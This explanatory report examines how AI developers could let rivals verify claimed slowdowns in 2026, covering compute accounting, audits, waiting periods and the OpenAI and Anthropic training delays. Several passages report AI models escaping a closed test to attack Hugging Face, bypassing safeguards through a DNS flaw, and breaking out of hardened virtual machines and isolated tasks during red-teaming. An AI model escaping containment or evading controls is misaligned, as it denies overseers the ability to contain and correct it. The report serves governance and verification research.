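# Voluntary transparency measures that make one AI developer's restraint credible to rivals

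## What must a rival see before it believes an AI developer has slowed down?

Voluntary transparency measures are steps an AI developer takes, before any law or treaty requires them, to let outsiders check how it uses its computing power. They matter most when a developer claims restraint, meaning it has chosen to develop more slowly than it could. Companies began to make such claims in 2026. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, the companies building models at or near the highest existing capability, signed an open letter on "pacing" the technology. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level appears. At the end of November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was delaying the training of its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of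 its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how states could check one another's AI work, that one-sided caution can weaken the cautious party without reducing the danger from everyone else's systems. Slowing down has some benefit even if no one believes it is happening. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slower American industry would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to imitate and weaker algorithms to steal. But a rival, meaning anyone whose own pace depends on what the developer does, has reason to slow down in return only if it thinks the slowdown is real.

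### Compute, and why outsiders can count it

Compute is the computing power used to build or run AI systems. Engineers count it in chip-hours or in FLOP. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and total FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size. Thousands of chips are wired together into a cluster so they can work on one job, and a data center houses one or more clusters. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million.

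A developer uses its compute mainly for training, inference and research experiments. A training run processes large amounts of data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that govern how the model behaves. Inference means running an existing model, either for customers or inside the company, where models write code and carry out tests for the staff. Research experiments are smaller jobs that try out new algorithms and data, and their results are used in the next big training run.

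*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes two invented companies, one that is holding back and one that is not. The company that is not holding back uses about two-thirds of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers, and leaves 7% idle. The company that is holding back uses 20% for capabilities work and 51% for customers. Both could own the same chips and run them equally hard, so a rival that knew only how many chips each company had could not tell them apart.

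Compute is the easiest input to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives five reasons. Frontier training needs huge amounts of compute, which have doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The machines are bulky enough to detect. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Instruments can measure compute. Finally, few companies have it, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Baker and colleagues compare the alternatives and note that electricity has too many other uses to be a clean indicator, while stored algorithms take up almost no space. Developers also often rent their compute, so another company knows at least how much they rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from firms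 such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Compute is still only a proxy for capability. Chips and algorithms improve, so each year a developer can train a more capable model with the same number of chips or the same number of FLOP. Its models could therefore improve quite fast even if its total compute stayed flat.

### What a developer might mean by slowing down

The narrowest claim a developer can make is that it has postponed a training run. To believe it, a rival needs evidence that no cluster available to the developer is running a job of that size. Even a verified delay may slow progress less than the rival expects, because the developer's experiments continue. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls the result a software overhang, in which unused improvements accumulate and produce a burst of progress once the run goes ahead.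 Later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland uses a forecasting model to estimate that a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage of a training run, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. If the estimate is roughly right, a rival could fully believe the announcement and still see no reason to change its plans.

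Under a cap on research compute, a developer promises to spend no more than a set percentage of its compute on making models more capable. To check this, an outsider needs the company's total compute, a record of every sizeable job, and a rule for deciding which jobs count as capabilities research. The rule is difficult to write. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to avoid it, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more skeptical of input limits in general, saying they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also look fairly easy to game.

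Under a waiting period, a developer waits a set number of days after training a new model before using it for AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Total FLOP is nearly useless as evidence that a developer is observing the wait. An outsider has to know which model ran in each internal job. Lifland points out that the outsider also has to know that researchers did not reach the restricted model through the company's own public product, or get the same help from a competitor's product.

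Lifland projects that a 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the period of fast progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from forecasting models built by the same group, the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. A stricter measure is the freeze, which elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define as a capability level above which the developer may not use models for AI research at all.

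In a full pause, the developer stops both training and capabilities research. If it does this by shutting down its data centers, the claim is the easiest to check, because a closed data center uses little power. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require such shutdowns, with inspectors and satellites watching the closed buildings. A pause is harder to demonstrate if the developer keeps serving customers. It requires checks that monitored compute only runs inference from permitted models, for instance by recomputing a sample of the outputs, as Lui (2026) describes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. It also requires some way of accounting for compute outside the monitoring.

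Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. To the extent that other frontier developers agree, rivals will hear claims of partial slowdowns, which need more detailed evidence than claims of a stop or pause.

### Who has to be convinced

Competing companies see a developer's products, prices and release dates, and they hire its former staff, but none of this shows them the models it keeps for internal use. They have some experience of trusting one another's audited accounts, so an auditor with a reputation to lose might convince them that a developer has slowed down. They fear losing customers and talent, and they can see a short slowdown by one competitor as an opportunity.

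The developer's own government doesn't have to take much on trust, because it can pass laws that compel answers and can punish lies. It could also vouch to others for what it learns.

It is doubtful that anyone abroad would accept an AI developer's word. Foreign governments have satellites and intelligence services but no right to ask a foreign company for anything, and they may not regard the company as separate from the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts read AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the London laboratory DeepMind. The analysts treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American power. A reader with that outlook would see a statement by an American company, a report by an American auditor and a certificate from Washington as coming from one source. Arms control dealt with the same problem partly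 by doing without a neutral party. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union used their own national bodies to check each other, whereas an international agency inspects under multilateral nuclear agreements.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and evidence that is hard to fake

A developer that has slowed down has good reason to announce it, but one that is racing ahead has at least as much reason to make the same announcement, since a rival that relaxes is easier to beat. Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and can send it even when it is false.

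A costly signal is a sacrifice that an honest sender will make more readily than a dishonest one. The standard example, which Patell and Guest take from the study of international crises, is mobilizing troops, an expense that a government would rather avoid if it doesn't intend to fight. They also describe "tying hands", where the sender arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word. A public pledge ties a developer's hands a little, because breaking it would damage the developer's reputation. A statement in its financial disclosures would tie them more tightly, because the developer would be liable if the statement were false. Dean and Larsen want compute reports to be included there or somewhere with similar liability.

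Patell and Guest discuss a government that promises not to use advanced AI against other states' survival. That is a different kind of restraint, but the two weaknesses they find in costly signals also apply to an AI developer's promise to slow down. First, the gains from breaking the promise may come to exceed the penalty. A fine or a scandal that deters a company today could look trivial once the company is close to a decisive lead. Second, intentions change. Boards replace chief executives and chief executives change their minds, so even a sincere signal gives a rival little evidence of what the company will intend months later.

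Other evidence is credible because it is hard to fake, whatever the developer's motives. Examples include a reading from a tamper-resistant meter and the finding of an auditor who has seen the full records and can compare them with the cloud provider's. Both are attestations, meaning confirmation from a source other than the developer that a claim about compute is true.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose a rival gives a 30% chance that the developer is sincere, and suppose a sincere developer would manage to produce a certain piece of evidence 90% of the time. Everything now depends on how often an insincere one could produce it too. If the answer is 60% of the time, then once the evidence appears

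belief = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%.

If an insincere developer could produce it only 10% of the time, the 0.6 becomes 0.1 and

belief = 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79%.

The sincere developer did the same thing in both cases. A bare announcement leaves the rival's belief at 30%, because either kind of developer can make one whenever it likes and both are equally likely to do so.

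By the same arithmetic, one piece of evidence can persuade some audiences less than others. A foreign government that starts with a 10% belief that the developer has slowed down reaches only 50% after seeing the stronger evidence. If it also suspects that the auditor is biased toward the developer, the 10% estimate for the chance of faking is too low. Missing evidence also affects belief. If the rival expected the stronger evidence and doesn't see it, its belief drops from 30% to about 5%, even though a sincere developer may have withheld the evidence only to protect its secrets. Specialists call this conflict between proving restraint and protecting secrets the transparency-security tradeoff.

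*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, as too coarse to rule out covert development. That seems right when the rival is a hostile government. A competing company with a milder suspicion might find the figures more useful, particularly if it can compare them with what it knows of the developer's chip supply.

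### The two tasks of any check

Baker and colleagues imagine a Prover that wants to show it is keeping to a rule and a Verifier that wants to check whether it is. They show that the Verifier has two tasks, which are to confirm that the Prover uses its declared compute as stated and that it has no significant undeclared compute.

A developer might describe a declared job falsely, such as by calling a training run customer traffic, or describe it accurately and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rule. It might also run undeclared jobs, either on clusters the Verifier knows about or on clusters it doesn't. A "significant" violation here means one that uses roughly as much computing as thousands of advanced chips can do over several months. Smaller violations could fall within the margin of error.

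A developer that wants to cheat will pick whichever route is least likely to expose it, so a check is about as strong as its weakest part. Put this back into the Bayes example. An auditor who would catch a mislabeled job nine times in ten, but a hidden cluster only four times in ten, leaves a cheat with a 60% chance of a clean report. The rival's belief after a clean report is therefore 39%, and the excellent record-checking has bought nothing. (This supposes that hiding a cluster is no more trouble than mislabeling a job. In practice it takes money and accomplices, which helps the Verifier.)

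Restraint is especially hard to prove because it is a claim about what did not happen. According to Baker and colleagues, a Verifier can skip part of the work when the claim is positive, such as that a company ran a certain amount of compute for a certain purpose. A developer can show that it used a billion chip-hours to serve customers without accounting for the rest of its compute, but to show that research took less than a fifth, it needs the rival to accept its figure for total compute.

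One successful check also doesn't settle the matter for long. *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)* models a joint pause by two countries and finds that compute keeps growing even when both honor it. A secret dash would then take less time and leave the other country less time to react, so deterring it takes more monitoring than it did at the start. A developer that slows down alone would similarly have to show a nervous rival more as the slowdown continues and the developer acquires more chips.

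A developer that does not want to wait for an agreement can make four kinds of disclosure. It can publish compute totals, such as the FLOP used in its largest training run. It can have outsiders confirm how it uses its clusters, either from its records or with technical checks on the machines. It can report its training runs to its own government or a foreign one. And it can open its data centers to inspectors, who can count the chips and compare their findings with the company's declarations.

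## What did the developers that slowed down in 2026 let outsiders check?

OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders check very little. Between August and November 2026, both announced that they had delayed training their strongest models. Both gave reasons, and OpenAI later published an account of the security work it had done during the delay. But there is no record of an outsider confirming that a training run stopped or restarted when the company said it did, so rivals had to take the dates on trust.

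### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit it to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued.

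A weaker duty seems to have survived. A reader's comment under *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story on the forum LessWrong, quotes an appendix to the revised policy. The appendix says that when Anthropic has a lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. A rival would find this harder to check than the old promise, because the size of Anthropic's lead depends on other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic itself can only guess at.

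The February change also affects how much weight a rival should give to any later promise. The old commitment was an attempt at what Patell and Guest call "tying hands", and Anthropic released itself from that commitment by publishing a new version of the document.

On June 4 Anthropic returned to the subject in a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which said that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a joint one. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's proposal as a way for leading labs to slow or pause frontier training together, and notes the strict limitations attached to it. Anthropic's evidence was about the danger. It included an optimization test in which Mythos Preview, a model the company had not yet released, sped up code 52-fold. A foreign reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had a much better research tool than the public knew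 of and did not intend to stop alone.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The first slowdown came soon after OpenAI models escaped from a closed test in July 2026, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed an unreleased model, Astra. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy.

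OpenAI delayed Astra's release, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to do so. This was the closest any of these episodes came to outside confirmation, but the official confirmed only that the administration had received notice. Outsiders could see when Astra came out, and customers were using it by September 11, five weeks after the announcement. But Axios had found the intended release date unclear, so outsiders couldn't tell how long the delay was.

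On August 18, OpenAI went further, reporting in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to how well it did. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

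The August pause is more believable than a bare announcement because OpenAI was following a rule it had written before it knew which model would trigger it. As Fortune points out, OpenAI had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. However, OpenAI also ran the internal evaluations that helped trigger the rule.

OpenAI's statement left out most of what a rival would need to check the slowdown. TechSpot observes that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had started or when it would return to its normal pace. The company described the two-week pause in the past tense, so outsiders could not have looked for signs of it while it was happening. Even with exact dates, they might have seen little, because chips that stop doing reinforcement learning can serve customers or run experiments, and the data center uses much the same power.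 The phrase "intended for deployment" also leaves open what OpenAI did with models it meant to keep for its own researchers.

OpenAI also had other possible reasons to train less that summer. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of compute by September, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Such a company would want to move chips from training to serving customers whatever it thought about safety. TechSpot also asks how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders influenced the decision. These other motives don't show that OpenAI was insincere, but they weaken the evidence that it was sincere, because an insincere company might have done the same.

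Altman warned that OpenAI's new safeguards used a meaningful amount of compute, and estimates put the monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute of the models being monitored. This might have helped outsiders distinguish a careful company from one that only wanted to look careful, since the second would hesitate to use that much compute. But the figure came with no records that an outsider could compare it against.

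OpenAI stopped training again in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The breach exploited a flaw in the handling of DNS, which turns website names into numerical addresses. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days and that training restarted on October 1, so training must have stopped around September 20.

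Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on October 24 that OpenAI had announced the restart the day before. In the three weeks between the restart and the announcement, twice the length of the pause, a rival relying on the company's announcements could have believed that training was still suspended. A competitor deciding whether to hold back its own run would have needed to know about the restart within days.

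The October announcement came with more technical detail. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and evaluation into offline environments, then set its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), reach the internet by new routes, and pass messages between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in a widely used piece of software. This is one of the few things in these announcements that outsiders could check, because other security researchers can test such a flaw. The disclosure is good evidence that OpenAI did serious security work, but it provides no evidence about whether the training runs stopped for 11 days.

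### Anthropic's commitment in September and delay in November

The first measure was embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic promised to admit them, more than two months before it announced a slowdown. The essay called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and set out three steps. Admitting embedded evaluators was the only one Anthropic took by itself, and Amodei called it the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. The other two were coordination among companies in democracies, parts of which would be legally difficult without government support, and coordination between governments.

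That autumn, at Anthropic's invitation, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that it guessed AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This was the only outside measurement of a developer's speed during this period, and it showed Anthropic speeding up less than four weeks before the company announced a slowdown.

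On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. No security incident prompted the delay. It was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", according to a passage quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The experimental 14-day wait would apply to any model that "advances the frontier".

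The supporting details described how Anthropic was using the time. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), it was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems, and had set up tightly restricted clusters to guard its models against theft. These figures are the company's own. Someone with inside access could check them, but confirming them would not prove that Anthropic had slowed down, since a company training at full speed could also fix 18,000 security issues.

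Embedded evaluators could probably have confirmed the delay itself, since Anthropic had begun working with some by November. So could the cloud companies that rent Anthropic its hardware, although one of them, Google, also competes with it. The press coverage includes no confirmation from either group.

Even an evaluator with full access would struggle to confirm that a developer had deliberately delayed a training run, because the original start date exists only in a plan and runs also slip for ordinary reasons such as late chips and software bugs. If an evaluator confirmed that no large pretraining run began in November or December, a skeptic could still ask whether Anthropic would have been ready to start one. A developer could address this by giving an auditor its training schedule well before it decides to postpone anything, but none of the 2026 announcements mention doing this.

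News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new frontier models, while the Associated Press and Lotz described a delay to training. The difference matters to a rival because a company that pauses releases can keep training models and use them internally, while one that delays a training run can still release what it has already built.

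Amodei argued that a six-week delay was a real concession because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If he is right, the delay was a sacrifice that rivals could treat as evidence of restraint. But they would not have seen that sacrifice in Anthropic's share price. The shares had begun trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and the Associated Press reports that they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A single day's price has many causes, though, and investors may have expected customers to like the news.

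The 14-day wait is harder to observe than the delayed run, because a breach might involve only some researchers using a model a week early. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to establish when the wait begins. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages. For each checkpoint it wants to use, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and files the hash with an auditor. It may then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ends.

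Hashes are attractive because they reveal nothing useful about the model, yet any change to the weights produces a different hash. If an auditor later finds a model being used in the company's research, comparing hashes shows whether the developer filed it and how long ago. But to find the model, the auditor needs trustworthy records of what runs inside the company. The developer also has some room to argue about which models must wait, because this proposal requires a wait only when a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait. Anthropic's phrase "advances the frontier" leaves the same room, and Anthropic currently decides what it means.

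### How much time the measures buy

Even a rival that believed every word of the November announcement would have to estimate its effect on Anthropic's progress. The best available estimates come from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock, who drew them from the AI Futures Project's modeling.

| What the developer does | Length | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postpones one pretraining run while research continues | 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
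| Waits before using each new model for AI research | 14 days | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks. Superintelligence: 37 days |
| Waits before using each new model for AI research | 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months. Superintelligence: 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

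The superintelligence figures are from Gould and Bostock, and the rest are from Lifland. Lifland stresses that the numbers for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions. Those numbers are also based on assumptions that Lifland calls generous, namely that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. A developer that applied the wait only to major new models would lose less time. The 14-day figures are based on the developer continuing to wait throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has so far promised an experiment.

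It also matters when the group expects this period to begin. After METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. If AI contributes less to research than they expect, a waiting period would also gain less time, since it works by withholding AI help.

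The six-week postponement delays the capabilities that worry people by two or three days, about 6% of its length. METR's measured range is 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so six weeks of work at Anthropic might contain anything from eight to 18 weeks of progress at the old pace, and that range is too wide for anyone to detect a difference of three days.

The 14-day wait would be worth roughly five to ten times as much as the other concession if Anthropic kept it up, even though it sounds smaller. But outsiders have less chance of seeing it, which is awkward for a developer that wants credit for restraint.

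In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, writing that it could greatly reduce the risk. Neither measure comes close to providing that much time, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide it. They estimate that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day waited, and a 60-day wait by 2.1. At the 60-day rate, a year's delay would take a wait of almost six months, and probably longer, since the delay gained per day evidently falls as the wait gets longer.

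### How rivals responded

Rivals responded mostly with statements. At the end of July, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that after the August pause, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The title of Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, suggests that the tone was more urgent by September 9. At a staff meeting that week, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though Siddiqui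 notes that the labs might struggle to agree on one.

Amodei's September essay appeared days later, and leaders of some of the largest AI companies backed its call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI's second suspension began about a week after that, but OpenAI attributed it to the model that had reached the internet, and there is no sign that the company was responding to Anthropic.

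The closest test of whether OpenAI would imitate Anthropic's delay came on November 30. Hours after Anthropic announced it, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. They want laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The coverage mentions no new delay at OpenAI, which had resumed training its most advanced models two months earlier.

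OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did propose a limit that an outsider might be able to measure. He suggested that developers commit to not letting their models' perplexity fall below an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score generally means a better model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a commitment would help but prefer other methods. Their main worry is that developers could game the limit, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly and so appear to comply. Pachocki concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect advances made after pretraining, which would include the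 reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August.

Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did less in public. Google employees signed the petition alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but employees do not decide when Google trains its models. Neither Lotz nor Gangwar reports a matching delay by Google or xAI.

Chinese readers had particular reasons for doubt. Fudan University's attention to the limits of the June proposal was a mild sign of it. A more suspicious analyst could point out that Anthropic was on its way to a stock market listing and would benefit from looking responsible. The analyst could also cite Amodei, who promised in the September essay that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the United States' lead. In the November essay announcing the delay, he warned that authoritarian states must not build AI first and repeated the call to maintain export controls.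 To someone in Beijing, the delay might look like a precaution by a leading company that fully intended to win the race. Proof that the run had not started would do little to change that impression, because it would confirm what Anthropic did in December but not what it aimed to do in the longer term.

### Would a pause that others could check have changed more?

Lifland believes that American developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because the Chinese government was determined to race, the developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The argument depends on the pause being large and visible. China's leaders would hardly take a two-day loss seriously, and they would not take a pause seriously if they suspected a trick.

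Amodei's theory of how one company influences its competitors supports the case for visibility, though Amodei rejects a pause. In the "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and recruits and customers reward the company until competitors copy the practice. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. Recruits and customers can reward restraint only if they can tell which company is showing it.

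The main reply is that a unilateral pause gives competitors too much of an advantage. Anthropic gave this reason for its February change and again in June. The petition's signers, who worked at four competing companies, also acknowledged that no single lab could slow down alone without falling too far behind. Proof that a company has stopped doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse, because an opportunistic competitor would then know exactly when to speed up.

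Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the theory of influence itself, arguing that Anthropic has the most influence over other developers when it leads, so it races to stay ahead, which pushes them to race toward superintelligence too. Mowshowitz also suspects that what recruits say is less informative than it seems. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice they think it wants to hear about, which would give competitors a false idea of what matters in hiring.

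The short story *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* imagines a full halt that costs the company's owners $150 billion to $250 billion. As fiction, it isn't evidence of how markets would behave, but it raises a good objection to relying on sacrifice alone. In the story, a Morgan Stanley analyst who has seen the losses still asks why Anthropic really did it. Losses that large would convince most people that the company was serious, but they might still be unsure whether it had discovered something frightening or had given up for some other reason, and a rival would respond differently in each case.

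The events of 2026 can't settle the dispute, because nobody tried a pause that was both large and open to checking. Competitors may have failed to match the delays because they were short or because they were poorly evidenced. The evidence that openness can spread is slightly better. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and an accord sponsored by the White House later advocated similar steps across the industry. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy but much less of its lead than it would by halting, which may be why others found the idea easier to accept. As one modest use of the arrangement, those evaluators could sign a statement that Anthropic started no large pretraining run before January. They would have to specify how much computing makes a run large.

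## Can outsiders check a published training compute total?

Any statement that a developer has started no large training run needs a measure of size. The usual measure is the run's total FLOP, which is also about the easiest figure for a developer to publish. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies already track it for regulators and could release it the same day. Outsiders can often tell whether a published total is possible, but they can rarely confirm that it is true. Even a true total can fall while the developer's progress speeds up.

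Anthropic recently came close to publishing a total when it wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), and many of them considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the statement and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of the models.

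### Two ways to calculate a total

One calculation starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The training software then works backward through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. The total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and *Estimation*, a methods guide from the research group Epoch AI, counts only the active ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 is dense and has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

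The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for memory or for one another. Epoch AI puts it at 30% to 50% for large training runs. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of these chips therefore perform

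100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about 29 days.

The two calculations should give roughly the same answer. To understate a run to someone with access to the records, a developer would have to falsify its data and its machine logs consistently.

Two honest developers could still report different totals for identical runs. Some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers, but Epoch AI doesn't adjust for this, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, objects that companies' figures would not be comparable for reasons like these. A developer could answer most of this objection by publishing its counting rules with the total.

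### What outsiders can find out for themselves

The manufacturer's specification sheet gives a chip's peak speed. The number of chips is harder to find, but a site's power supply limits how many it can run. Epoch AI starts with the H100's 700 watts, multiplies by 1.82 for the rest of the server, and then by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. By this formula, 100,000 H100s draw about 138 megawatts, so a site with that supply cannot run many more at full power.

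OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity reached about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million at the same date, with a range of 0.84 million to 1.72 million.

These limits are far too loose to test a total. At 40% utilization, Anthropic's estimated capacity could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. So an outsider who knew the exact number of chips would learn only that Anthropic could have trained more than a hundred such models in a year. To check the figure for one model, the outsider would need to know which chips trained it and for how long. Release dates put a rough limit on the time, but training runs have no standard length. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer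 runs. An outsider also can't treat the number of chips in the largest building as the limit for one run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers train a model together.

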